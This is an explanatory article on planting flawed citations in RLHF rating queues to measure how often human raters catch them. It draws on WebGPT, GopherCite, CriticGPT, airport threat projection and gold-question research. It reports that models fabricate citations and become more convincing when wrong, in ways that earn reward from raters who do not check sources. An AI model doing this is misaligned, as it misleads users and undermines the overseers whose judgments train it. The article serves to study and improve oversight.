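# Planting flawed citations to measure how often raters catch them

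## Why raters are tested with citations known to be bad

A planted-citation test measures how often the people who rate an AI system's answers notice a bad citation. An evaluator puts citation flaws in known places in some answers, then mixes those answers into the raters' ordinary work without telling them which ones they are. The raters' detection rate is the share of planted flaws they report. This rate matters to developers because they train AI systems on raters' judgments. If a rater misses a bad citation, the answer containing it can be used in training as an example of a good answer.

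### How ratings train a model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. It starts with a language model that can already write answers, called the policy. The policy writes two answers to the same question, and a rater picks the better one. People are too slow and expensive to judge every answer produced in training, so developers use a few tens of thousands of these choices to train a second model, the reward model. It takes a question and an answer and predicts, as a single number, how much raters would like the answer.

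In a common version, the gap between two scores stands for the odds of a rater's choice. If answers A and B receive the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

so a lead of one point corresponds to a preference of about 73%. Training penalizes the reward model whenever it gave a low probability to the choice that the rater actually made. Nothing in the formula depends on whether that choice was correct. If raters keep preferring answers whose citations do not bear them out, the reward model fits its data better by scoring such answers higher.

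Developers then optimize the policy against the reward model. They can train the policy to give higher-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Or they can leave the policy unchanged, sample many answers to each question and keep the one with the highest score. Both methods rely on the raters' judgments, including those in which the raters missed a flawed citation.

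### Answers that carry their own evidence

Factual answers are hard to rate because a rater who doesn't know the subject has to research every claim. Two early systems tried to make this easier by having the model supply its evidence. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 to search the web, collect passages and write a paragraph-length answer with numbered references to them. At DeepMind, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, built GopherCite, which gave an answer with one verbatim quotation from a web page. Both systems are long out of date, but the teams published their rating procedures in detail.

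A claim is a statement in an answer that could be true or false. A citation is a source, often with a quoted passage, that the answer gives as evidence for a claim. The citation supports the claim if the source, read in context, bears it out.

A citation can fail to support an answer that is correct, as one example from GopherCite shows. The question was which town in West Yorkshire, on the River Aire, is home to a rugby league team. GopherCite answered "Castleford", which fits the description, and quoted a sentence from a page on Castleford saying that the town is home to the Castleford Tigers. The raters marked the answer plausible but not supported, presumably because the quoted sentence doesn't mention the county or the river.

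Raters can also accept a citation as support for a false claim. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan, and the raters accepted the support. Menick and colleagues made a larger comparison using TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. Raters found 59.3% of the answers both plausible and supported. Raters who saw the same answers without the quotations, next to a list of trusted correct answers, judged only 22.4% of them true. Comments from the first group suggest that they could see the claims were not literally true, so the gap probably comes more from the instructions than from careless reading. Because a planted-citation test measures only how well raters judge support, it does not show whether they can tell truth from falsehood.

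For each of two answers, WebGPT's raters read the references, rated how trustworthy the sources were, and marked every claim with its level of support and its relevance. They then compared the answers on several points and gave an overall verdict. A comparison took about ten minutes on average. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge, and Nakano and colleagues did not require raters to do their own research. For most of the project, raters had to mark individual claims only a tenth of the time.

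Only the overall verdict went into training. A WebGPT rater could therefore notice a bad citation, mark it, and still prefer the answer for its other merits, and the reward model would learn only of the preference. (The team tried training on some of the other marks too, without much gain in accuracy.)

GopherCite's raters ticked one box if the answer was a plausible reply and another if the evidence supported it, then chose the answer they preferred. To count as support, the evidence had to be "sufficient to convince you that the whole answer is true". The raters saw the quotation and the page's title but no link, and the instructions told them not to look anything up. They could therefore notice that a quotation was irrelevant, but not that the next paragraph of the page contradicted it. The reward model had the same limitation because it also received the quotation without the rest of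 the document.

WebGPT and GopherCite both had software that could prevent invented quotations. WebGPT could add a passage to its references only if the software found that text on the open page, and GopherCite's software could restrict it to exact quotations from the retrieved documents. A model that writes references from memory has no such safeguard and can cite works that do not exist.

### Approval and agreement

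Suppose raters approve 900 answers out of 1,000. This could happen if 900 answers have sound citations and the raters catch all 100 bad ones. It could also happen if 600 answers are sound and 400 are bad, and the raters approve every sound answer but catch only 100 of the bad ones. The approval rate is 90% in both cases, but the detection rate is 100% in the first and 25% in the second. Raters who never looked at a source and rejected one answer in ten for clumsy writing would also have a 90% approval rate.

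*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) scored the citations in research reports by 14 language models on whether the link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the specific facts. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 100% on links, 93.7% on topic and 47.7% on facts. A rater who checked only that each link opened a page on the right topic would approve nearly all of that model's citations, even though about half don't support the facts they are cited for.

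I would not rely on the exact figures, and evaluators shouldn't either, because other AI models did the scoring and people checked only 50 to 100 of their judgments. The procedure also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, which may have produced some failures that a human reader would forgive. Still, the gap between the results of the topic test and the fact test is large.

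In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) built an extreme version of a careless evaluator by training a preference model on surface features of citations, with no information about whether the cited works existed. This model preferred the output of post-trained models (those that had been through the later stages of training, which usually include human feedback) 86% of the time, and further analysis traced the preference to the number of citations. Yet post-trained models fabricated citations more often than the base models they came from, 56.7% against 4.8%. Naboulsi notes that this does not prove that reward causes the fabrication, since plain instruction-following could also explain it. No human raters took part in the comparison, so it shows what approval without checking would favor but not how often people check.

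A rising approval rate during training may mean that the policy is citing better, or that it has become more convincing when it is wrong. Nakano and colleagues warned in 2021 that their procedure gave models an incentive to pick references that raters would find convincing, whether or not these reflected the evidence fairly.

Developers check their raters mostly by measuring how often they agree with each other or with the researchers. WebGPT's raters agreed with one another 73% of the time and with the researchers 74% of the time. GopherCite's team admitted people to its main pool only if they matched the researchers' ratings at least 85% of the time, and 24 of 100 candidates qualified in the first round. Several people then rated each answer, and the team used the majority rating.

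Checking whether raters agree catches people who have misunderstood the task or who click at random, but it does not catch a flaw that everyone overlooks. If three raters each miss 30% of bad citations independently, a majority vote misses 21.6%, and any two raters agree on a bad citation only 58% of the time. If all three instead use the same shortcut, such as glancing at the page title, and so miss the same 30%, the majority vote misses more bad citations (30%) even though the raters agree on every one.

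Comparing raters with the researchers helps only with flaws the researchers caught themselves. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) is a theoretical paper on a different problem, raters whose judgments shift under stress, but it makes the general point that a systematic bias can survive aggregation and may enter the learned reward.

In scientific peer review, several readers can miss the same flawed citation. The detection company GPTZero scanned 4,841 papers that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had accepted in 2025, and its staff judged 100 citations in 53 of them to be probable fabrications. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyzes those 100 citations. Three to five expert reviewers had reviewed each paper. Reviewers are not raters, though, and few of them would think it their job to look up every reference.

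### Counting catches

The remedy is to plant flaws whose location the evaluator already knows. If raters receive 200 answers with one planted flaw each and identify the bad citation in 120, they have caught 60%, and the evaluator can calculate this without estimating the policy's own error rate. The evaluator also needs answers with sound citations for comparison, because a rater who flagged everything would score 100%. Measuring how many of the policy's own mistakes raters catch would require somebody to find all of those mistakes first. *CiteCheck* (2025), a paper on building datasets for software that detects unsupported citations, estimates that collecting 7,000 errors from a system that errs 10% of the time means annotating about 70,000 samples. With planted flaws, the evaluator checks each item once, when making it.

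Evaluators already use a mild form of this test. Before each new task, GopherCite's raters judged four easy examples with known answers, and the team discarded the data of anyone who got fewer than three right. But the raters saw the correct answer after each example, and they finished all four before starting the real work. The exercise showed that a rater understood the instructions, but not whether they were still reading the quotations by the fortieth answer. Checking that requires hiding test items among the real ones.

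### How much evidence there is

A few literature searches in October 2026 found no published study that planted flawed citations in a live rating queue, where raters' judgments are used to train a model. The searches were not exhaustive, and a company could run such tests without publishing them.

The nearest published case is a set of baselines in the GopherCite evaluation. Menick and colleagues took questions with known correct answers and changed only the evidence shown beside the answer. For 115 questions, the raters' majority vote accepted the following shares as both plausible and supported:

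| Evidence shown with the correct answer | Accepted by raters |
|---|---|
| Paragraph that a human annotator had chosen | 83.5% |
| Sentence with the closest word overlap to question and answer | 51.3% |
| First sentence of the source article | 19.1% |
| Random sentence from the source article | 3.5% |

The last row comes closest to a planted non-supporting citation, and the raters did well on it, accepting only four of the 115 answers (3.5%). Some of those four may have been fair, since a random sentence from a very short article can happen to contain the answer. I take this as decent evidence that raters notice a crude mismatch when the quotation is right next to the claim, but it's little evidence about subtler flaws or sources that the rater has to open. The raters also rejected about one in six of the human-chosen paragraphs, so some rejections in the last row may reflect general strictness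 rather than a real catch. They were evaluating finished models, outside any training queue.

Other studies plant errors that are not citations. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), a study of how people rate machine translation, researchers added artificial error marks to earlier annotations, which raters then revised. On average the raters removed most of these marks, but a minority often left them in. An average detection rate can hide these raters, whose ratings go into the training data with everyone else's.

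Natural errors are the most plentiful material, but they are also the hardest to turn into a catch rate. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) cites a study in *The Lancet* that counted 4,046 fabricated citations in 2,810 biomedical papers. Like the NeurIPS count, this includes only the citations that editors and reviewers missed. Nobody can calculate the share they caught without also knowing how many they stopped.

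Preference results are even weaker evidence of how often raters catch flawed citations. WebGPT's raters preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, but that measures only what they liked. Nakano and colleagues did not directly test whether WebGPT hallucinated less than GPT-3, because their raters found subtle hallucinations hard to spot, and they did not report how many the raters missed.

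## How a planted citation flaw is made and checked

An evaluator plants a flaw by taking an answer with sound citations and making one of them faulty. Raters can find some flaws by searching for a paper's title, but others only by reading most of the paper. A single detection rate for "bad citations" therefore means little unless the evaluator knows which checks the raters had to make.

### Five flaws and the checks that expose them

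Suppose a policy answers a question about clinics with this sentence, followed by a link and a short quotation: "Harrow and Singh (2019) found that text reminders cut missed appointments at a Leeds clinic from 20% to 14%, and that the drop lasted a year." (The studies, names and figures are invented.) In the clean version, the paper exists, contains the quoted words, and reports both the drop and how long it lasted. Each flawed version changes only the citation, including the authors' names in the sentence if necessary.

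| Version | Source cited | What the rater would find | Check that exposes the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Harrow and Singh (2019), the full study | Both findings and the quoted words | None |
| Source does not exist | Marsh and Delgado (2020) | No such paper in any database | Look it up |
| Invented quotation | Harrow and Singh (2019), with a sentence calling reminders "the cheapest fix we tried" | The paper supports the claim but doesn't contain that sentence | Search the page |
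| Finding credited to the wrong source | Okafor (2021), a study of a clinic in Hull | Okafor mentions the Leeds figures in the introduction and credits Harrow and Singh | Compare the two papers |
| Related source without support | Harrow and Singh (2017), a patient survey at the same clinic | Patients said they would like reminders, but there are no attendance figures | Read the source |
| Support for only part of the claim | Harrow and Singh (2018), a report on the first three months | The drop from 20% to 14%, but nothing about a year | Read the source against each part of the claim |

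The missing paper and the invented quotation are fabricated citations. Crediting Okafor with the finding is a misattributed citation, and the patient survey and the three-month report are non-supporting citations.

The evaluator deliberately keeps the claim true in all six versions. If the evaluator instead left the citation alone and changed 14% to 4%, a rater might flag the answer because the number sounds wrong, without opening the source. The test would then measure knowledge of the subject as well as source checking. However, some raters will forgive a poor citation for a true claim they believe, so evaluators have to tell them in the instructions that it still counts as a flaw.

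Each flaw also comes in easier and harder forms. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* sorts the 100 fabricated NeurIPS citations by their most obvious defect. Sixty-six were complete inventions, and 27 mixed real details with false ones, such as authors who did publish together in 2020, but under a different title. In four, the main defect was a working link or identifier that led to an unrelated paper, and 29 others had this as a secondary defect. Two contained unfilled template text such as "Firstname Lastname", and one was a plausible title that matched no real work. The paper rates the unfilled templates as trivial to detect and the working links as very hard, because a rater who clicks one sees a real paper and may stop there. These ratings are one person's judgment, and nobody timed or counted detections.

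Even looking up a title can mislead. One of the 100 fabricated references had already appeared in the reference list of an early version of another paper, so a search for it could have returned a hit.

### Building the item step by step

1. Take an answer that the policy wrote, check every citation in it against its source, and save a copy of each page.
2. Choose one citation and change it, leaving the rest of the answer as it was.
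3. Record which citation changed, what it was before, what kind of flaw it now has, and why it fails.
4. Give the altered answer to a second expert, who confirms that the flaw is real and that there are no others.
5. Keep the unaltered answer as a clean control.

Checking the original answer takes most of the work. The evaluator has to check every citation, because the scoring would count it as a false alarm if a rater correctly flagged a natural flaw elsewhere in the answer. Few long answers pass this check. In the audit by Onweller and colleagues, the best model's citations supported the facts 77% of the time. If flaws occur independently, an answer from that model has about a 45% chance of being entirely sound if it has three citations, and a 7% chance if it has ten. GPT-5.4's citations supported the facts 48% of the time, so fewer than one in a thousand of its ten-citation answers would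 pass. Evaluators will mostly have to use short answers, or single passages cut from long ones. They could also repair the natural flaws first, but then the answer is no longer quite what the policy wrote.

Saving the pages matters because web pages change or disappear. A source that did not support the claim in March may support it by June, and the rater would then be right to approve the citation.

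The record lets someone else score the test. For the three-month report, it might read: "The answer says the drop lasted a year. The cited report ends after three months and gives no later figures." The scorer compares the rater's comment with this record and counts a catch only if the rater identifies the flawed citation, so a comment like "the sources look weak" doesn't count.

The second expert should check the answer for problems before reading the record, then say whether the record is right. Confirming that a paper doesn't exist takes minutes, but confirming that a paper doesn't support a claim takes longer, because the evidence may be in an appendix, and two careful people can disagree over whether eleven months of data support "a year". Evaluators will want to drop disputed items, but they should report how many they dropped, because natural citations also include borderline cases,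 and a set without any will probably be easier to judge than the policy's own mistakes.

The clean control is identical to the flawed answer except for one citation. If raters also flag that citation in the clean answer, something other than the flaw is prompting them, perhaps a paywall on the cited page.

The closest published method for planting flawed citations covers only the references themselves. Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) built software to detect false references. Their paper, *CiteCheck*, is unrelated to the 2025 paper of the same name on unsupported citations. They collected 982 references to real physics papers and related works, grouped them by topic, and divided each group at random. They left 356 unchanged as controls. An AI model, GPT-4o-mini, changed small details in 300 others, such as an author's name or the year, and turned the remaining 326 into references to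 papers that don't exist. For each altered reference, the model returned the original, the altered version and a description of the changes. The researchers didn't check whether a cited paper supported a claim, so their method covers only flaws that a rater can find by looking up the reference.

The paper's examples also show how errors get into the controls. Of the four original references it prints, two have years that don't match their preprint numbers. One gives 2009 for a preprint from October 2001, and the other gives 2011 for a preprint from April 2007. A delay in publication is unlikely to explain these gaps. Software that correctly flagged such an error in an unaltered reference would lose points.

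### The precedent in computer code

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues' *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) is still the fullest account of how to plant errors in real rating data. They planted bugs to train and test CriticGPT, a now outdated GPT-4 model that writes critiques of other models' code. Saunders and colleagues had earlier used deliberately misleading summaries in a similar way.

The team took questions and ChatGPT answers from OpenAI's training pipeline, keeping answers that were at least half Python code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into these answers. After inserting each bug, they wrote an explanation of it as if they had found it while reviewing someone else's code.

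The contractors also had access to a critic model, and the team asked them to confirm that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. This is a mild filter. If the critic finds a bug with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the bug passes with probability 1 − p³. A bug the critic finds half the time passes 88% of the time, and one it finds nine times in ten passes 27% of the time. The team also did not enforce the rule strictly, but they report that it made the bugs noticeably subtler, both for the critics and for the researchers themselves. They updated the critic twice, so later bugs were checked against a newer model.

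An evaluator could run an automatic citation checker three times on each planted item in the same way. This would remove the giveaways but bias the set against that checker, so anyone who later used the same items to measure how much the checker helps raters would underestimate its benefit.

To see how often people catch such bugs, the team had contractors from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers review the altered code and write critiques. They reported a median of five years' Python experience, took about 50 minutes per example, and could run the code and look things up. Others then read the critiques without knowing who or what had written them, and scored each from 1 to 7 on whether it pointed out the recorded bug.

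Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did, though the paper gives the rates only in a chart. The filter had put the critics at a disadvantage, which makes their lead more convincing. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' lower score mainly to shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries, and lastly to the difficulty of some bugs.

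The record was useful in this scoring because people agreed much more on whether a critique mentioned the recorded bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. The ratings also support having a second person check the items. During training, the contractors who inserted the bugs also rated critiques, including one made from their own explanations, and they typically scored that one higher than independent raters did.

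#### Inserted bugs and natural ones

For comparison, the team collected natural bugs that ChatGPT had produced and an earlier rater had caught and described. The inserted bugs were harder for people to spot than the natural ones and more severe on average.

The comparison included only natural bugs that somebody had already caught, so it doesn't show that planted bugs are harder to catch than natural bugs in general. It left out the natural bugs that everybody missed, which are the ones that do the damage in training.

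In a further experiment, the team ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers, most of them not code, that a rater had called "flawless". Where CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases they said the problem substantially lowered their rating. When other contractors rated "flawless" answers again without a critique, they found only 6% similarly poor. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had picked out, and reading a critique can lead someone to find fault. But it seems clear that raters had missed many real errors.

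CriticGPT learned mostly from inserted bugs and came to leave out many types of error that were rare among those bugs. Human raters could narrow their attention in the same way if they keep seeing the same few planted flaws and learn afterwards that these were tests.

#### People working with the critic

In the assisted condition, contractors opened a review form that CriticGPT had already filled in. They could keep, delete or edit its comments and add their own. They often deleted comments or kept them unchanged, but less often added new ones.

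The teams' critiques were substantially more comprehensive than those of contractors working alone, but no more so than CriticGPT's. The teams reported fewer imaginary bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT did, though more than unaided contractors. On the natural bugs, raters preferred the teams' critiques to unaided contractors' 60% of the time, and preferred CriticGPT's to unaided contractors' 63% of the time. These preference rates are weak evidence of how many bugs each group caught.

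But on hard problems from programming competitions, critiques made no significant difference to how often contractors chose the correct solution. The contractors saw two solutions, one of which passed its tests, and had 20 minutes to choose without running the code. The team suspects that the problems were too hard for the critics, since finding solutions had taken far more computing than writing the critiques did.

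### Checking that the flaw doesn't look planted

Raters can catch a planted flaw for the wrong reason if the editing leaves traces. McAleese and colleagues tested for this by training discriminators, models that read a piece of code and predict whether someone has tampered with it. Small discriminators struggled, which suggests the edits left no obvious traces. Larger ones did steadily better, but this is hard to interpret because a model good enough to find the bug can infer the tampering from the bug itself.

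An evaluator can test whether people can spot planted citation flaws without checking the sources. People who haven't seen the items read an equal mix of clean and altered answers, with links disabled and no search engine, and guess which ones were altered. If they get clearly more than half right, they must be relying on the answers' appearance or on what they already know about the literature. Small trials prove little, because with 50 answers, pure guessing gives between 18 and 32 correct about 97% of the time.

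Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, planted contradictions rather than citation flaws, and checked them more directly, by asking people whether the text read naturally. One AI model mapped the claims and evidence in 257 papers from AI conferences, and another, GPT-4.1, rewrote selected passages to contradict the original. This produced 1,164 contradictions, in everything from central claims to minor details, for testing AI systems that review papers.

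Human raters checked 50 of the rewritten sentences and judged that 34% did not follow coherently from the sentences around them, while only 8% sounded obviously AI-generated. With a sample this small, the share of incoherent sentences in the whole set could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 48%. In one published example, the authors call their method "simple and training-free", but the rewritten sentence says it needs extensive training and offers nothing new, which no author would write about their own work. A subtler rewrite raises a threshold from 0.2 to 0.5 but also changes five other details of the experiment.

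Teo and colleagues argue that such awkward wording should make planted errors easier to find than real ones. They cite as evidence that every reviewing system they tested did worse on 211 withdrawn papers with genuine errors. Their tables support this only in part. Their best system caught 41% of the planted contradictions when it pooled four reviews and 28% with a single review. It caught 26% of the genuine errors under a lenient matching rule and 16% under a strict one. But an older system, AI Reviewer, caught 6.5% of the contradictions and 9% to 14% of the genuine errors. The withdrawn papers were also mostly in mathematics and physics, whereas the planted errors were in AI papers. The awkward wording is a real defect, but these results can't show how much easier it made the planted errors to find.

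Replacing a citation avoids most of this trouble because the prose around it stays as the policy wrote it. Any clue to the flaw will be in the reference itself, such as formatting that differs from its neighbors or a title that sounds slightly off. In the physics version of *CiteCheck*, the instructions for fabricated references required every title to include an invented name, such as that of a method or a dataset. One title, for a paper on gravitational waves, included "Using the HelioTrace Method". The detection software scored 98.3 out of 100 on the fabricated references and 81.7 on those with small changes, using a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms. Titles like this one may explain some of the gap, though a paper that doesn't exist is also easier to detect than a wrong year.

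To make a convincing fabricated reference, an evaluator can take a real one on the same topic, change its title and authors as little as possible, and then search to confirm that the altered reference doesn't match a real source. For flaws that raters must read the source to catch, the replacement should be a source that the policy could well have found, ideally another result from its own search.

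### Choosing a realistic mix of flaws

The choice of flaws can change the detection rate as much as the choice of raters. Suppose raters catch 90% of missing sources but only 20% of partially supported citations. The detection rate is 55% if the set has equal numbers of the two, but 27% if it has nine partially supported citations for each missing source. For the rate to be informative about training, the mix should resemble the mistakes the policy makes.

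The best guide is an audit of the policy's own answers. If there isn't one, published audits of deep-research systems, which search the web over many steps and write long reports with citations, can serve instead. Subtracting each of the scores from Onweller and colleagues from the one before gives a rough breakdown of where flawed citations first went wrong. This assumes that every citation that fails the link test also fails the topic test, and that every one that fails the topic test also fails the fact test.

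| Model | Citations with any flaw | Of these: link failed | Of these: page on the wrong topic | Of these: right topic, facts not supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52% | 0% | 12% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 11% | 26% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23% | 6% | 13% | 81% |

For all three models, most flawed citations lead to a working page on the right topic. The failed links include paywalls, deleted pages and timeouts, so the share of invented sources is smaller than the share of failed links. The high fabrication rates that Naboulsi found suggest that a policy that writes references from memory would invent far more sources.

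The mix of flaws also depends on how much the policy searches. When Onweller and colleagues limited GPT-5.4 to two tool calls (separate uses of a tool such as web search), 79% of its citations passed the fact test, but only 17% did with a limit of 150. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 80% to 58% over the same range. At every limit, more than 92% of both models' links worked and led to relevant pages. Heavier searching therefore produced more flaws that a rater has to read to find, but hardly any more that a rater would notice at a glance. Planted items should come from answers written under the same search settings as the answers in the queue.

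The topic and fact tests don't show whether a better source was available, but another audit, *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), checked this. It put 303 questions to nine AI search and deep-research services in August 2025. An AI judge compared each statement in an answer with every source the answer listed, whether or not the statement cited it. In the paper's worked example, three of seven citations are wrong. Two belong to a statement that none of the listed sources supports. The third belongs to a statement that a different listed source supports, so it is close to a misattributed citation. A simple count of bad citations would not separate these two cases. *DeepTRACE* reports that the search engines often made the second kind of mistake, but doesn't give a rate for it.

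They do give the share of citations whose source supported the statement, which among the deep-research services was 79% for GPT-5, 72% for YouChat, 62% for Copilot and 58% for Perplexity. Gemini's figure is 50% in the paper's table but 40% in its text. These figures are rough, because the judge's verdicts on support correlated only moderately (0.62) with people's on 100 checks. They also can't be compared directly with those of Onweller and colleagues, who matched citations to sentences differently. Both audits found that unsupported citations are common in these systems, but the services and models they tested have since changed.

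Neither audit separates partial support from no support, and neither counts invented quotations. If software restricts the policy to exact quotations, as it could in GopherCite, planting invented quotations tests raters on a mistake the policy can't make.

For a policy that searches the web, a reasonable starting set of 100 planted flaws would have about 80 non-supporting citations, 14 misattributed ones and 6 fabricated ones. Without data on how the 80 divide, the evaluator could split them evenly between sources with no support and sources with partial support. Six fabricated citations are too few to give a separate detection rate, since each catch changes the rate by 17 percentage points. An evaluator who wants a separate rate for each flaw should plant equal numbers of all five, then weight the results by how often the policy makes each mistake. The weighting corrects only for the mix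 of flaws, so the results need a further correction if planted flaws are easier or harder to catch than natural ones of the same kind.

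## How planted items are placed in the rating queue

The evaluator must decide how many planted items to put in the queue, which raters get them and what the raters know about them. Each decision can change the detection rate even if the raters' skill stays the same. The best-documented danger concerns prevalence, the share of items in the queue that contain a flaw. People tend to miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare.

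### Why people miss rare targets

The evidence comes mostly from visual search, in which people look at an image and report whether it contains a target. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) used cluttered displays of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs, in which people looked for a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, but 30% when only one display in a hundred did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) lists replications with letters, driving hazards, luggage, mammograms and skin lesions.

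In the luggage version, untrained people looked for guns and knives in X-ray images. According to Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, they missed about 20% of the weapons when 20 of 40 bags contained one, and about 40% of the same weapons when 20 of 1,000 bags did. Training doesn't seem to remove the effect, since Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) also found it in professionals in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*.

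Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, came closest to a planted-item test. Over nine months they added 50 mammography cases with cancer and 50 without to a hospital screening service's ordinary work, slowly enough to leave the share of cancers almost unchanged. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases together, so half the cases they saw had cancer. The radiologists missed a much larger percentage of these cancers in the clinic than in the later reading. Rarity may not explain the whole difference, because a special reading session probably has fewer interruptions than a working day.

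*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications to see what changes when targets become rare. People's criterion became stricter, meaning they wanted more evidence before they reported a target. Their sensitivity, or how well they could tell targets from everything else, showed no reliable change. Under the usual statistical model, someone who catches 84% of targets and wrongly flags 16% of clean images could end up catching 69% and flagging 7% just by becoming stricter. An evaluator who counts only catches could mistake this for a loss of skill.

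Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the average may be exaggerated, though Caruso and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to differences in study design. There is also some dispute about the cause. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attributed most of the misses to wandering attention.

It's unclear how far these results apply to checking citations, which is not much like searching an image. Deciding whether a source supports a claim is closer to sorting borderline cases into categories. In some sorting experiments that Caruso and colleagues describe, people who got no feedback widened a category as its members became rarer, so they flagged more cases. If flawed citations are rare, raters could therefore become stricter about partial support but less likely to look up whether a paper exists.

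### What share of the queue to plant

The risk is greater when the policy's own citations rarely fail. By the earlier estimate from Onweller and colleagues' audit, more than half of the best model's three-citation answers would contain a flaw. Planting a few more flaws in a queue of such answers would make little difference.

Suppose a fraction q of the policy's own answers contain a flaw. The evaluator makes a fraction s of the queue planted items and adds the same number of clean controls. The overall prevalence is then s + (1 − 2s)q:

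| Planted items as a share of the queue | Prevalence if 2% of the policy's answers have a flaw | Prevalence if 30% do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 30% |
| 1% | 3% | 30% |
| 5% | 7% | 32% |
| 25% | 26% | 40% |

A queue with many planted flaws can make raters look more alert than they are in ordinary work. If raters behaved like the people in the luggage experiment, they would miss 20% of bad citations in a test where half the answers had a flaw, but 40% in an ordinary queue where 2% did.

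How often each kind of flaw appears probably also affects whether raters catch it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports data from a screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rare and common targets were different objects, so their appearance may explain some of the gap. Still, a rater who often meets weak sources and almost never an invented one could easily stop looking up titles. This is a reason not to plant equal numbers of all five flaws, since doing so makes invented sources seem more common than they are.

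For a policy with few natural flaws, it is reasonable to start with 1% planted items and 1% clean controls. A rater who judges 40 answers a day would then see two of each in a five-day week, so a useful estimate takes many raters or many weeks. An evaluator who needs results sooner could give a random half of the raters a higher share of planted items and compare the two halves. That would at least show how much the prevalence of flawed citations affects how often raters catch them.

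### Planted threats in airport screening

Airports plant threats partly because security officers are more likely to miss threats that rarely appear. Threat image projection software inserts stored X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives into the images of some passengers' bags while officers inspect them. It makes threats appear more often, gives officers feedback and records how many they catch. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that at many airports under EU rules, officers who fall below a minimum catch rate must retrain and pass a test before they screen bags again.

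Officers at the airport studied caught 88% of the projected threats. The researchers sampled 600 of the images with projected threats and had 51 officers rate how realistic they looked. After the researchers corrected for having sampled extra misses, 34% of the images counted as unrealistic. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In others, the placement made no sense, such as a gun on top of a small purse, where nobody would hide one. The problem affected 65% of images of loose items in trays but only 8% of images of bags.

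Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the catch rate probably overstates how many real threats officers would find, since unrealistic images should be easier to spot. They still defend using it to compare officers, because those who catch more projected threats also do better on a certification test. Such comparisons would be less useful to an AI developer, who wants to know how many bad citations raters miss overall.

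An airport that shows its screeners fake threats every day maintains the alertness it measures, but a developer who plants many flawed citations for one week and then stops will probably lose that alertness among raters. Planting also has a mixed record of improving detection. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, a 2016 study, reported that inserting catch trials, which are cases with a known answer, did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

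### Gold questions in data annotation

Companies that pay people to label data similarly mix gold questions, which are tasks with known answers, in with the real tasks. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) studied how to choose these questions and how to pay for good answers to them in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*.

In this model, the company cannot observe an annotator's effort. In one version, the annotator considers each question properly with probability θ and otherwise flips a coin. The company estimates θ from the answers to n gold questions and pays a bonus if the estimate clears a threshold. If θ stayed fixed above the threshold, the chance of the annotator missing the bonus through bad luck would shrink exponentially as n grew.

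But annotators adjust their effort to the test. Luck matters less when there are more questions, so they can lower their effort closer to the threshold and still expect the bonus. The company can adjust the threshold and the pay to keep effort at the level it wants, but then the chance of failing shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n). If that formula held exactly for small tests, going from 25 questions to 100 would cut the chance by a little more than half.

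The model leads to two criteria for gold questions. The answer should be certain, because on a disputed question a thoughtful annotator can look the same as one who guesses. The question should also have the same format as the ordinary ones, or annotators will make an effort only on the gold questions. Liu and colleagues suggest using between a few tens and a hundred gold questions. To find candidates, they run a reward model over unlabeled pairs of answers and take the pairs on which it is most confident. They suggest that experts could then filter the list.

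This would be a poor way to pick planted citation flaws, because a reward model that had learned to score unsupported citations highly could be confident and wrong, and the clearest cases are likely to be the easiest to catch. The first criterion still applies to the answer key, but the flaw need not be obvious to a rater.

Liu and colleagues tested their approach on 90 people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person answered nine questions, two of them gold, by choosing the safer of two replies. For half the participants, the gold questions looked like the others. The other half saw the same two questions with an added line telling them which reply to select. Everyone earned £1, plus £0.50 if they got both gold questions right.

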